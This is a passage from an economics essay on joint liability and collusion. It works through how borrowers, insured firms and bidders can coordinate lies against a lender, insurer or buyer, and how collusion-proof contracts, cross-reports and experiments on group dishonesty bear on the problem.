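Their remedy is to cap the surcharge at the size of the instalment. With an instalment of 10 and a surcharge of 10, Mina pays 20 whether she admits Tara's failure or hides it. The cap is an example of a *coalition incentive constraint*, a condition ensuring that members cannot gain as a group by lying together. This is stricter than requiring that no borrower gain by lying alone. Tara cannot fake a success on her own because she has no money, so a lender that considered only individual lies would miss the problem.

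The cap makes it harder for the bank to tell borrowers apart. In the example, the best loan it can now offer a safe pair charges each about 119, plus another 119 if her partner fails. Risky borrowers take individual loans at about 167 and have no reason to switch, because both loans would cost them 100 on average. A safe borrower pays about 118 on average for a loan that costs the bank 100. Even competing banks could not just cut her rate, because risky borrowers would then want the same loan. But they could cut it and turn some applicants away, which Gangopadhyay and colleagues show would leave safe borrowers somewhat better off.

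The bank could instead offer everyone the same individual loan. If half of all borrowers are risky, that loan would cost a safe borrower 120 on average. Joint liability would save her 20 without the cap but only 2 with it. The saving depends heavily on the mix of borrowers, but in general the cap narrows the range of cases in which joint liability helps.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues think the cap is realistic. Lenders usually require the group to repay some or all of a defaulter's debt or lose access to future loans. The defaulter usually pays her fellow members back later, so a member who covers for her partner rarely loses more than one instalment. The cosigners' liability in Stiglitz's example was also well below the cap, since each neighbour owed 110 on his own loan and 30 on the other's.

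A capped surcharge removes the profit from hiding a failure only if admitting it brings no other penalty. If the lender also raises the group's interest rate next year, or refuses to lend to Tara again, it is again worthwhile for Mina to cover Tara's instalment quietly. They might reasonably see this as ordinary help between neighbours, and the lender may not mind, since it receives both instalments on time. But an insurer that set premiums from such a record would charge too little, because the record would omit some failures.

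### Keeping quiet about a neighbour's accident

An accident can get worse if it is hidden, whereas a borrower's failed project usually doesn't. Suppose Alder, one of the two chemical firms, learns that a tank at Birch is leaking. If Alder tells the insurer now, the cleanup will cost the two firms 10. If it says nothing, the damage will grow to 30, but the insurer may never find out. Alder pays half of whatever the firms are charged.

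Speaking up costs Alder 5. Staying silent costs it 15 if the leak is discovered and nothing otherwise, so silence is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is less than one in three.

More generally, let *s* be Alder's share, *L* the loss if it comes out now, *G* the amount by which the loss will grow, and *q* the chance that it comes out later. Disclosure costs Alder *sL*, and silence costs it *qs*(*L* + *G*) on average. Since *s* cancels, silence is cheaper when *q* is less than *L*/(*L* + *G*). Shared liability therefore favours exposing a loss that will grow and come to light, such as one from a tank that is about to burst, and hiding a loss that will probably stay hidden, which may include one from a slow seep under an industrial estate with a dozen possible culprits.

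A larger share makes Alder care more, whichever choice is cheaper.

| Chance that the leak comes to light later | Average bill for the two firms if they keep quiet | Alder's gain if its share is one tenth | Alder's gain if its share is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.7 from silence | 3.5 from silence |
| 33⅓% | 10 | None either way | None either way |
| 60% | 18 | 0.8 from disclosure | 4 from disclosure |

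If Alder had no share, it would be indifferent, and a small favour or an old grudge could decide whether it informed on its neighbour. A share gives it something to weigh against the unpleasantness of informing. Suppose Alder would lose goodwill worth 3 by informing. If the chance of discovery is 60 per cent, Alder informs only if its share is more than three eighths. If the chance is 10 per cent, a larger share is worse for the insurer, because any reward for disclosure must also be larger.

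The calculation changes if Alder's share depends on when the leak comes out. Suppose Birch owns 10 and Alder pays only what Birch cannot. Alder pays nothing if the leak comes out now and 20 if it comes out later, so it prefers disclosure however small the chance of discovery. Birch prefers silence because it would certainly lose its 10 by admitting the leak but might keep it by saying nothing.

Birch may be able to pay Alder to stay silent. If the chance of discovery is one in five, a payment of 6 leaves both better off. Alder receives 6 and expects to pay 5.2, because after discovery Birch would have only 4 left to put towards the damage and Alder would owe the other 26. Birch expects to lose 6.8 instead of 10. Such a deal is possible whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. This is the same threshold as before, so how the rule divides the bill matters only if the firms cannot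 compensate each other.

These thresholds assume that the people who decide to keep quiet will still be there to pay. A manager at Alder who has an even chance of leaving before the leak is discovered, and who would then escape the consequences, will prefer silence as long as the chance of discovery is below two in three. The public gains from early disclosure whatever the chance of discovery, because a leak that nobody traces still contaminates the groundwater and causes damage of 30.

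Limited liability also gives the firms a reason to stay silent, especially about the largest losses. Suppose the leak could grow to 100. If the firms could pay that much, they would want to disclose it whenever the chance of discovery was above 10 per cent. If they own only 16 between them, they can lose at most 16 by waiting, so they will prefer silence unless the chance is above 62.5 per cent. The insurer or the victims would bear the other 84.

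## Misreporting risk together

Alder and Birch can also mislead their insurer before anything goes wrong, when it asks how risky they are. This lie is harder to catch than a hidden leak, because even a badly run firm has no accident in most years.

### Asking each firm about the other

Suppose a low-risk firm has a serious loss in 10 per cent of years and a high-risk firm in 30 per cent. The insurer wants to charge 4 a year for low risk and 10 for high risk, but it cannot tell which firms are which. Alder and Birch are both high-risk, and each knows this about the other because they have seen each other's tanks.

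If the insurer asks each firm only about itself, both will claim to be low-risk. It therefore also asks each firm about the other, charges 10 to any firm that its neighbour accuses of being high-risk, and rewards a firm for exposing a false claim. To discourage false accusations, it makes the reward a bet, as the bank did with Mina and Tara. The accuser wins 16 if the accused firm has a loss that year and pays 4 if it does not. On average, the accuser gains 2 if the accused firm is high-risk and loses 2 if it is low-risk.

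If the firms have no side contract, this works. Birch expects Alder to denounce any lie, so it has nothing to gain by lying, and Alder is in the same position. Both admit to high risk and pay 10, and the insurer never has to pay a reward.

With a side contract, both claim to be low-risk and each vouches for the other. Together they pay 8 instead of 20, so each saves 6 but gives up a reward worth 2. If Alder were actually low-risk, Birch could still buy its silence for anything between 2 and 6.

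A larger reward does not help. If the insurer offers 20, the firms can stage a denunciation in which Birch claims to be low-risk, Alder exposes it and collects 20, and Birch pays the 10 it would have owed anyway. The insurer could prevent this by fining Birch 20 to cover the reward. But Birch would then pay 30 if exposed and 4 if not, so it would pay Alder up to 26 for silence, which is more than the 20 Alder would give up. Any fine large enough to make staging pointless also makes silence worth more to the accused than the reward is to the accuser.

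The coalition incentive constraint for this pair requires that telling the truth cost the two firms together no more than any other pair of statements. Here the truth costs 20 and the joint lie costs 8, so the constraint fails. In general, let *T*(*m* | *t*) be the average total a pair pays if its true risks are *t* and it claims *m*. The insurer needs *T*(*t* | *t*) ≤ *T*(*m* | *t*) for every pair of true risks *t* and every alternative claim *m*.

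If the insurer bases premiums only on what the firms tell it, *T* does not depend on their true risks. Every pair of firms will choose the cheapest statements, so the constraint can hold only if all statements cost the same in total. The insurer then has to charge everyone the same premium, perhaps 7 if half of all firms are high-risk. Low-risk firms would pay 7 for cover that should cost them 4, and some would probably drop it.

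### Charging for losses

The insurer can still tell the firms apart by their losses. Suppose it charges 1 a year plus a surcharge of 30 after a loss. A low-risk firm pays 1 + 3 = 4 on average, and a high-risk firm pays 1 + 9 = 10. A high-risk firm therefore saves nothing by claiming to be low-risk to get this policy. The insurer could even offer the same policy to everyone without asking about risk, so Alder and Birch would have no risk reports to coordinate.

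A firm that must pay a surcharge of 30 after every loss still bears some of the risk it bought insurance to avoid. The surcharge also gives both firms another reason to hide any loss they can.

The surcharge has to be larger when losses are larger and rarer. It must equal the difference between the two premiums, here 6, divided by the difference between the two chances of a loss. With chances of 10 and 30 per cent, the surcharge is 6/0.2, or 30. With chances of 1 and 3 per cent, it is 6/0.02, or 300. If a firm in the second case can pay a surcharge of only 50, the insurer has to charge low-risk firms a premium of 3.5 so that they still pay 4 on average. A high-risk firm that lies then expects to pay 5 (the 3.5 premium plus an average surcharge of 1.5) instead of 10.

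| Yearly chance of a loss (low risk, high risk) | Surcharge after a loss | Premium | Average cost to a high-risk firm that claims low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| 1%, 3% | 300 | 1 | 10 |
| 1%, 3% | 50 (all the firm can pay) | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.1%, 0.3% | 50 (all the firm can pay) | 3.95 | 4.1 |

In the last row, the surcharge needed to deter the lie would be 3,000, and a liar pays almost exactly what an honest low-risk firm pays. The insurer could also raise premiums later based on the firms' loss records, but useful evidence would take a long time to accumulate. If the annual chance of a loss is 1 per cent for a low-risk firm and 3 per cent for a high-risk firm, two low-risk firms have an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a loss, and two high-risk firms have a 54 per cent chance. Lies about rare disasters are therefore hard to deter, particularly if the firms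 are small compared with the damage they could do.

Joint liability can help here by making more wealth available after a loss. Suppose six firms each agree to pay 50 whenever any of them has a loss, so that one accident brings in 300. If all six are low-risk, each needs to pay a premium of about 1.1 to bring its average cost to 4. If all six are high-risk and lie, each expects to pay about 9.4, which removes nearly all of the gain from lying. One high-risk firm posing as low-risk in a group with five low-risk firms would still save about 5, but it would cost each of the others about 0.95, so they would have good reason to expose it or keep it out.

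However, this depends on the firms having accidents at different times. If all six bought the same faulty valve and their tanks always failed together, the insurer could collect 50 from each firm only once, so it could deter the lie no better than if each firm were liable alone.

### When a good borrower wants a bad partner

*Group Lending with Adverse Selection* (Laffont and N'Guessan, 1999) analyzes the same problem for a bank with no competitors, whose borrowers have no wealth and differ in their chance of success. Suppose a successful project returns 120 and a borrower could earn 12 doing something else. A good borrower always succeeds, and a bad one succeeds half the time. With individual loans, the bank has to let a successful borrower keep 24, or bad borrowers would not apply. Good borrowers also keep 24, although they would have accepted 12.

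If the borrowers know each other's types, the bank can avoid this by offering pairs a choice of two loans. Under both, each borrower owes 108 if both projects succeed. If only one succeeds, its owner owes the full 120 under the first loan and 84 under the second. Two good borrowers have no reason to avoid the first loan, because neither will ever fail. Two bad borrowers take the second. Each keeps 12 when both succeed and 36 when only she does, and each of these happens a quarter of the time, so she averages 12. The bank learns everyone's type from the choice of loan and leaves nobody with more than she could earn elsewhere.

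Suppose a good borrower and a bad one pose as two bad borrowers. The good borrower's partner fails half the time, so she is equally likely to owe 84 or 108 and keeps 24 on average. The bad borrower's partner never fails, so she keeps only 6 on average and would rather not take part. But the good borrower can pay her 9, which leaves each of them with 15 on average instead of 12. The bank's scheme therefore works if and only if borrowers cannot pay each other.

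Laffont and N'Guessan show that if all pairs can make such payments, the bank does best to give every pair the loan with payments of 108 and 84 instead of offering a choice. Two good borrowers or two bad ones still keep no more than they could earn elsewhere, while a mixed pair keeps 6 more. More generally, if bad projects succeed with probability *p* and outside earnings are *u*, a mixed pair gains *u*(1 − *p*)²/*p*. This is less than the *u*(1 − *p*)/*p* that the good borrower alone would gain from an individual loan, so lending to groups still helps the bank.

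In this model, good borrowers prefer bad partners, which is the reverse of what Ghatak found. His safe borrowers avoided risky partners because they had to pay extra when a partner failed. Here a borrower pays less when her partner fails, so a good borrower and a bad one can gain by teaming up. If half of all borrowers are good and borrowers can choose their partners, every pair may be mixed. The bank then loses 6 per pair, compared with an average of 3 if pairs formed at random.

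### Replacing the partner's word with the partner's results

*Collusion and group lending with adverse selection* (Laffont, 2003) extends this to a model in which good projects can also fail and each borrower at first knows only her own type. But neighbours tend to be of similar types, perhaps because they farm similar soil, and the bank can use that similarity.

Suppose a good project succeeds eight times in ten and a bad one five times in ten. As before, success returns 120, the borrower could earn 12 elsewhere, and half of all borrowers are good. A borrower's partner is of her own type four times in five. Each loan costs the bank 40.

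The bank asks each borrower whether she is good or bad. It charges a successful borrower 108 if her partner claims to be good and 93 if her partner claims to be bad. A borrower can't lower her payment by lying, because it depends only on her partner's claim. A good borrower usually has a good partner, so she pays 105 on average when she succeeds, while a bad borrower pays 96. Counting the times they fail, both are left with 12 on average, and the bank keeps the rest.

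If the borrowers collude, they all claim to be bad and owe 93. The bank would have done better not to ask, because it could have charged everyone 96 on an individual loan.

Laffont's remedy is to base a borrower's repayment on whether her partner's project succeeds instead of on what the borrowers report. A successful borrower owes 118 if her partner also succeeds and 68 if her partner fails. On average, she owes 108 with a good partner, who succeeds eight times in ten, and 93 with a bad one. These are the same amounts as before, but the borrowers can no longer change them by agreeing on what to report.

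| What a successful borrower owes | Do the borrowers collude? | Bank's average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | Makes no difference | 22.4 |
| 108 or 93, depending on what her partner claims | No | 26 |
| 108 or 93, depending on what her partner claims | Yes, so always 93 | 20.5 |
| 118 or 68, depending on whether her partner succeeds | Makes no difference | 26 |

Laffont proves that if neighbours are similar enough, this simple group loan is the best collusion-proof contract among those in which each borrower reports only on herself. His case for group lending depends on borrowers being able to collude, because otherwise a scheme based on reports would do at least as well.

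Limited liability restricts the result because a successful borrower has only 120, and the payment is already 118. If partners were of the same type less than about 77 per cent of the time, the bank would need to charge more than 120, so it would have to leave good borrowers some extra profit. The scheme based on reports reaches this limit only below about 62 per cent. Laffont remarks in a footnote to an earlier version, *Collusion and Group Lending with Adverse Selection* (2000), that only limited liability stops the bank from taking the borrowers' whole surplus. The insurer had the same difficulty when it needed a surcharge of 300 from a firm that had only 50.

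Laffont also considers cross-reports, in which the bank asks each borrower about both types and punishes the pair if their answers differ. Colluding borrowers can avoid the punishment by giving matching answers. He shows that no such scheme can be both collusion-proof and fully efficient if the loan terms don't depend on how the partner's project turned out. If the terms do depend on the partner's results, adding cross-reports can widen the range of cases in which the bank gets everything it wants.

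All of this assumes that the bank can verify success. Two successful borrowers owe 236 between them, but would owe only 68 if they could pretend that one had failed. Laffont notes that a borrower also has a reason to make her partner fail. He admits that in real group loans, by contrast, members pay more when a partner fails, and suggests that lenders may use such loans to encourage effort or enforce repayment. In a model like Ghatak's, where good and bad projects have the same average return, a borrower does pay extra when her partner fails.

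Cross-reports work better when the borrowers' side contracts are limited. Alder and Birch defeated the insurer's cross-reports because the example allowed them any deal they liked. In *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?*, Rai and Sjostrom (2004) study villagers who know one another's circumstances but cannot write complete insurance contracts. They find that the bank needs cross-reports to get the villagers to help one another efficiently, partly because reporting strengthens the bargaining position of a borrower whose project has failed. Presumably she can threaten to tell the bank that her neighbour has money and refuses to help. According to a 2002 summary of the paper, cross-reports remain valuable even if villagers can agree on what to tell the bank, as long as they cannot enforce promises that depend on how their projects turn out.

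### Dividing a bill and setting its size

Jointly liable parties cannot reduce their total payment by understating their risk together when the principal collects a fixed amount. Suppose three firms must share a bill of 100 for an accident that has already happened, in proportion to their reported risk scores of 5, 3 and 2. They pay 50, 30 and 20, and they would have paid the same if all three had halved their scores.

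If only the first firm halves its score, it pays 33.3, and the others pay 40 and 26.7. The principal still receives 100, but the other two firms together pay 16.7 more, so they have reason to expose the lie. Any rule that makes AI developers share a failed competitor's damages will need a formula for dividing them, and one like this would put the developers' interests in conflict.

Some of the firms can still collude against the rest. If the first two halve their scores and the third does not, they pay 41.7 and 25, and the third pays 33.3 instead of 20. The principal loses nothing directly, and the third firm probably knows the industry well enough to recognise the lie.

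The firms' interests change if the same scores also determine how much they pay in total. Suppose each firm pays a yearly fee of 1 per point, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance of an accident that costs 100.

| Average yearly cost | First firm (true score 5) | Second firm (3) | Third firm (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Only the first halves its score | 4.2 | 5 | 3.3 |
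| All halve their scores | 5 | 3 | 2 |

When the first firm lies alone, the second could expose it and bring its cost back down from 5 to 4.5, but joining in would reduce that cost to 3. The fee has given all three firms a shared reason to lie, even though the rule for dividing the bill has not changed. A requirement to hold reserves or submit to inspections could have the same effect if it became stricter as scores rose.

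The first firm does best if the others report honestly, so it wants to hide its lie from them. The others still have an incentive to check its score, if only to make sure everyone understates by the same proportion.

### Experiments on lying in pairs

These models assume that people will tell any lie that pays. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested how much pairs would lie for money. They put 280 people in Germany into pairs for twenty rounds of a dice game. Both players rolled in private, so nobody could check the results. The first player rolled a die and reported a number. The second saw that number, then rolled another die and reported a number too. In the main version, each player earned the reported number in euros if the two reports matched, and nothing if they didn't.

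| Who earned what | Matches reported in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 3.3 |
| Both earned the matching number | 16.3 |
| Second player earned €1 for any match | 12.2 |
| Second player earned €1 whether or not they matched | 8.3 |
| One person rolled both dice alone | 11.0 |

Pairs who shared the gain reported matches 82 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people playing alone. Some second players lied even when they would earn the same €1 whether or not they did. Reducing the first player's stake had almost the same effect as reducing the second's, although only the second player could complete a match. People seem to have cared whether the lie would benefit their partner.

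The players could communicate only through the numbers they typed, but many still coordinated, so a side contract can evidently begin without discussion. Half of the second players in the main version reported a match in every round. Five first players reported a six every time, and their partners always matched it. Only a third of the other second players matched in every round. In one pair, after five rounds of matching fours, the second player answered another four with a six, apparently to suggest that they both report higher numbers.

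Weisel and Shalvi obtained similar results with another 236 people in Britain. In *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the main version of the experiment. A later dice study, *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, describes the effect they found as similar but smaller. Replications matter here because there has recently been a series of retractions and fraud allegations in research on dishonesty.

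*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) gives the best estimate of the size of the effect, using data from 123 experimental treatments and 10,923 participants. Groups were scored from 0 for honest reporting to 100 for the most profitable lie, and the average was about 36. In versions of the dice game where both players shared the gain, second players reported matches 52 per cent of the time, compared with an honest rate of 17 per cent and Weisel and Shalvi's 82 per cent. Many people therefore pass up profitable lies, so a contract that satisfies every coalition incentive constraint may guard against more lying than would occur.

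Groups also lied less, by about 17 points on the same scale, when the money came from other participants or a charity. In most treatments, the money came from the researchers' budget. People may feel little more sympathy for an insurance company than for a research budget, although firms might hesitate if they thought about the people living near their tanks. Unlike Weisel and Shalvi, Leib and colleagues found no significant difference in lying between groups whose members gained equally and groups whose members did not, so it is doubtful that an insurer could prevent joint lies simply by paying its customers unequal amounts.

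In repeated dice games, players lied more as the rounds went on and were more likely to lie if their partners did. When the first player reported a six in every round, 68 per cent of second players reported the same number every time, compared with 26 per cent of other second players.

Players in these experiments shared gains, but none had to pay for a partner's loss, and Leib and colleagues left out studies that punished lying. Alder, by contrast, may have to help pay for an accident at Birch after vouching for its tanks, and could earn a reward by telling the insurer the truth. The experiments suggest that people will readily lie together when it costs them nothing, but they do not measure how often people would vouch for a partner whose failure they might have to pay for.

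## What holds a side contract together

In the examples so far, Alder and Birch had little trouble making a bargain. They had seen each other's tanks, so each knew what silence was worth to the other, and both kept their word. In practice, a firm may not know how much its neighbour stands to gain from a lie, and it can't sue if the neighbour breaks the agreement.

### Bargaining over a lie

Suppose Birch wants Alder to vouch for its tanks. Alder's word will save Birch 10 if the tanks are badly corroded and 3 if they are only slightly corroded, and only Birch knows which is true. Vouching costs Alder either 2 or 9, depending on how much it values the insurer's goodwill, and only Alder knows which. The two possible savings are equally likely, as are the two possible costs.

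| Joint gain if Alder vouches | It costs Alder 2 | It costs Alder 9 |
|---|---|---|
| It saves Birch 10 | 8 | 1 |
| It saves Birch 3 | 1 | −6 |

If the firms knew everything about each other, they would lie in the three profitable cases and gain 2.5 on average. But when Birch would save 10, it can pretend that it would save only 3, so that Alder asks for less. Birch would then get Alder's cooperation half the time for no more than 3, which is worth at least 3.5 to Birch on average. Birch will therefore admit to the larger saving only if the deal leaves it at least that much. By the same reasoning, Alder will admit to the lower cost only if it keeps at least 3.5. Each firm is in this position half the time, so a deal that keeps them honest with each other must leave them at least 3.5 in total on average, which is more than the 2.5 they gain from lying.

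They can still make a simpler bargain. If Birch can always buy Alder's word for 9, it will do so whenever that would save it 10. The firms give up one of the small gains and still gain 2.25 on average. In this example, keeping secrets from each other loses them only a tenth of their gain, but a principal who knows about the secrets can choose terms that make them lose more.

*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, brought this problem into the theory of contracts. There and in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), they imagine a third party who organises the collusion without already knowing any member's type. Each member tells the third party its type, and the third party then instructs the members what to report to the principal and what to pay one another. The third party aims to maximise the members' total gain,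 regardless of the effect on the principal.

The third party's proposal must meet three conditions. Each member must do at least as well by telling the third party the truth as by lying to it. Each must also expect to do at least as well by accepting the proposal as by refusing it and dealing with the principal on its own. And the payments among members must add up to zero, because the third party has no money of its own. In the example, a third party who wanted Alder to vouch in all three profitable cases would have to put in 1 on average, so it could not make that proposal.

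The third party need not exist. In a 1998 version of the second paper, Laffont and Martimort describe it as a shortcut for modelling the repeated dealings through which collusion emerges. They also assume that the members will keep the agreement. Both assumptions favour the colluders, so a contract that survives this kind of collusion should also survive less effective collusion.

The method leads to the *collusion-proofness principle*. Any outcome a principal gets when members collude, it could also get from a contract that gives them no reason to collude. When Alder and Birch both claimed to be low-risk, for example, the insurer could have got the same outcome by charging each of them 4 without asking about their risk. A principal looking for its best contract can therefore consider only contracts that satisfy every coalition incentive constraint. Collusion can still hurt the principal,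 because the best of those contracts may be much worse for it than what it could get if members did not collude.

Laffont and Martimort's proof assumes that if one member rejects the side contract, the other learns nothing from the refusal. It also assumes that the principal does not ask the members about the side contract itself. If the principal did, the third party could tell the members how to answer, the principal could then ask about those instructions, and there would be no obvious place to stop.

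### Members who resemble each other

A principal can also exploit the similarity between members, as Laffont's bank did with neighbouring borrowers. Suppose a town is building a fire station for two firms. Each firm values it at 10 or 4, with equal probability, and knows only its own value. Their values match four times in five. The town wants each firm to pay its full value, but a firm that values the station at 10 would rather claim 4.

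Laffont and Martimort start from a result that Crémer and McLean published in 1988. The town charges 10 to any firm that claims to value the station at 10. A firm that claims 4 pays 12 if the other claims 10, but only 2 if the other also claims 4. An honest low-value firm usually has a low-value neighbour, so it pays 4 on average. A high-value firm that lies usually has a high-value neighbour, so it pays 10 on average and gains nothing by lying. The town therefore collects, on average, the full value that each firm places on the station.

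This works even if the firms resemble each other only slightly, although the town has to raise the stakes.

| How often the firms have the same value | A firm claiming 4 pays, if the other claims 10 | A firm claiming 4 pays, if the other claims 4 | Town collects if both always claim 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 22 | −8 | −16 |
| 51% | 157 | −143 | −286 |

The last column shows what happens if the firms collude. They agree that both will always claim 4, and in the last two rows the town pays them. Neither firm has to reveal its value to the other, so private information does not stop them from colluding. The town would have done better to charge each firm 4 without asking for claims.

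In Laffont and Martimort's model, the government can also choose how much of the service to provide. If the members' values are weakly correlated, its best collusion-proof contract leaves high-value members some of their gain. It also provides less than the ideal amount of the service unless both members value it highly. Private information between the members barely helps the government here, and the coalition constraints look the same as they would if the members knew each other's values.

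When the members' values are uncorrelated, the government loses nothing to collusion, but it could not take their whole surplus even if they didn't collude. If they don't collude, the slightest correlation lets the government take all of it. Collusion removes this sudden jump, which always looked implausible because it depended on enormous bets.

Collusion also does little damage if the members are nearly identical. The government can then refuse to provide anything when their claims differ, which rarely happens if they are honest. Members who could prove their values to each other would avoid this by coordinating their claims. A third party who cannot see their values would first have to find out which pairs are mismatched, and a high-value member has a reason to claim a low value to the third party too. Laffont and Martimort show that the third party's problem is serious enough to let the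 government get close to the ideal outcome.

### Selling the job to the group

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) shows that a principal can often make collusion harmless by fixing its own payoff and letting the group's members divide the rest, instead of asking what each member is worth and trying to catch the liars.

In an example adapted from theirs, a buyer needs one of two firms to do a job. Each firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90, and only the firm knows it. The buyer normally holds an auction in which the lower bidder wins and is paid the higher bid, which is 60 on average. But the firms can first hold a private auction to decide which one will let the other win. If their costs are 15 and 75, the lower-cost firm pays the other firm 25 to bid 90, and the buyer pays 90 for the job.

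Che and Kim's buyer instead pays a fixed 60 to the *losing* bidder, who must then pay the winner its bid. Suppose the firms have costs of 15 and 75 and bid 50 and 70. The loser receives 60, pays the winner 50 and keeps 10. The winner does the job at a cost of 15 and gains 35. The buyer pays 60 whatever the firms bid, so together they keep 60 minus the cost of the work. They have the most to share when the lower-cost firm does the job, as it would without collusion.

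The buyer in this example wants the cheapest firm to do the work, but a principal often prefers a less efficient outcome because it can then pay less to members with private information. A group that owned the whole surplus would want to make the outcome efficient, but according to Che and Kim it cannot, because its members also have private information that they keep from one another. To change the outcome, they would have to give one another more than the group would gain from the change, as Alder and Birch found when they wanted to lie in all three profitable cases.

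Che and Kim prove that if members' types are unrelated, a principal can use this method to get any payoff it could get from members who did not collude. If the types are correlated, the method generally works with three or more members (with exactly three, one must have more than two possible types). It fails with two, the case Laffont and Martimort studied. An additional member gives the principal many more combinations of reports on which to base payments, so it can fix its own payoff while giving each member a reason to report honestly.

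### Colluding before they sign

Che and Kim assume that members accept the principal's contract first and collude afterwards. If the two firms in their example have costs of 75 and 84, they bid 70 and 73. The loser pays out 10 more than it receives, and the winner is paid 70 for work that costs it 75. Each was willing to sign because it knew only its own cost and expected at least to break even. If they had talked before signing, they would have refused the job, as they would whenever both costs were above 60. That happens one time in nine, and the buyer would then have to raise its price or go without.

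Quesada's *Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem* studies members who collude before deciding whether to accept the contract. If their side contract can also punish a member who refuses to join it, the contract that would be best without collusion no longer withstands collusion. Dequiedt (2006) finds that bidders in an auction can collude efficiently, despite their private information, if a third party controls who takes part and can arrange payments.

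These results depend on each model's assumptions. In Dequiedt's auction, each bidder can have only one of two values. Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2014), in *Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions*, cite two later papers in which values can fall anywhere in a range and early collusion costs the seller nothing. In their own model, a supervisor and the agent he supervises collude before signing, which usually hurts the principal. The principal can reduce the loss by letting the agent appeal to it directly. Nobody appeals in equilibrium, but the right to appeal lets the agent demand better terms from the supervisor. The principal also does worse in the model if the supervisor cares about the agent, which is a drawback of relying on neighbours.

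Early collusion seems the more realistic assumption for jointly liable groups. Borrowers choose their partners and apply together, and firms in the same industry know each other long before an insurer or regulator writes the rules. But if membership is compulsory, the parties can't collectively refuse to join, which makes Che and Kim's assumption more reasonable.

Che and Kim's result also requires members who do not mind risk and have enough money to cover their losses. In the example, the firms sometimes lose 15 between them so that the buyer's cost never changes. Mina and Tara had no money to lose, and two small chemical firms could not guarantee an insurer a fixed profit after a disaster. Everyone must also agree on how likely each type is, which is a strong assumption when even the members are unsure of their own risk.

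But limited liability does not always make collusion worse for a principal. In *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, Jeon (2005) considers a company with two divisions whose costs are correlated and that can walk away rather than lose money. The company cannot use large penalties, so it has to leave the divisions some profit even if they do not collude. Jeon finds that collusion then costs the company nothing extra. When one division has low costs and the other high, they would like to claim that both are high. But the low-cost division would then gain even more by hiding its costs from the third party, and getting it to tell the truth would cost more than the lie brings in.

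### Keeping a promise without a court

All of these models assume that members do what they agreed. Tirole (1992), in *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations*, distinguishes this approach from one in which the side contract must be self-enforcing, so that members keep it only because breaking it would leave them worse off. No court will enforce an agreement to deceive an insurer, so members have to rely on what each would lose later by breaking it.

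In the earlier example, Alder and Birch are both high-risk, and each saves 6 a year because they vouch for each other. Alder could keep its saving this year and also expose Birch, for a reward worth 2 on average. Suppose Birch would then stop vouching for Alder, and both would pay the honest premium from then on.

Let *s* be the yearly saving, *R* the reward, and *δ* the value today of receiving 1 next year. If Alder keeps the agreement, its savings are worth *s* + *δs* + *δ*²*s* + …, which adds up to *s*/(1 − *δ*). If it betrays Birch, it gets *s* + *R* this year and nothing afterwards. Alder therefore stays loyal if

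*δs*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *R*, or equivalently *δ* ≥ *R*/(*R* + *s*).

With a saving of 6 and a reward of 2, *δ* needs to be only 0.25. If the interest rate is 5 per cent and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that something else will end the arrangement, *δ* is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86. Future savings are then worth 36, so neither firm would betray the other for a reward of less than 36.

An impatient member needs a smaller bribe. If Alder is close to bankruptcy, or its manager expects to leave within months, *δ* might be 0.2. Future savings would then be worth only 1.5, and the reward of 2 would be enough. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, apply similar reasoning to regulated firms that offer jobs to government experts who hide evidence. If the firm deals with the agency only once, or is too impatient, the experts have no reason to believe the offer, so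 the government doesn't need to ban them from taking such jobs. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, also treats capture as the product of repeated dealings. The outcome depends on how much the firm, the regulator and the politicians above them value the future.

Larger groups are harder to hold together, because each added member raises both the chance that someone leaves and the reward for betrayal. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance each year of leaving the agreement for its own reasons, such as a change of owner, and that one departure ends it for everyone. Suppose also that a member who betrays the group collects a reward of 2 for each member it exposes.

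| Members | Chance that nobody leaves in a year | Value of future savings to each member | Reward for exposing all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 36.7 | 2 |
| 6 | 74% | 14.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 60% | 8.0 | 18 |

Two firms can easily keep the agreement and six can barely keep it, but ten cannot. The exact limit depends on the assumptions, particularly that the insurer pays a reward for each firm exposed. If the insurer instead paid a single reward of 2 no matter how many firms a member exposed, ten firms could still collude.

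One large temptation can also break an agreement that has survived for years. Suppose a tank explodes at Birch, and Alder can save 100 by being the first to show investigators the false reports. Alder will confess, because keeping the agreement would save it only 36 in future. Leniency programmes, which excuse the first firm to confess, rely on this temptation. If the firms know in advance when the temptation will come, the agreement may fail even earlier, because in the year before, neither firm has future savings to protect. If they know only that it might come, they discount future savings more. An agreement to understate the risk of rare disasters may therefore hold through every quiet year and break only after a disaster, when the principal has already suffered the loss.

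Joint liability makes betrayal less attractive, because the informer's own premium also rises, but it makes retaliation more expensive for the same reason. If Alder informs on Birch, Birch may hesitate to reveal Alder's violations in return, because that would raise Birch's premium again.

Members can strengthen an agreement by giving each other hostages. *Credible Commitments Using Hostages To Support Exchange* (Williamson, 1983) discusses hostages as a way to support honest trade when contracts are incomplete, but they can also support a conspiracy. Alder and Birch might exchange signed copies of falsified inspection logs. A member who would lose *H* if their log were released stays loyal as long as *R* is no more than *δs*/(1 − *δ*) + *H*. In the group of ten, a hostage worth 10 to each member would just cover the difference between 8 and 18. In the Russian networks that Ledeneva describes,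 everyone's guilt worked in much the same way, without anyone handing over a document.

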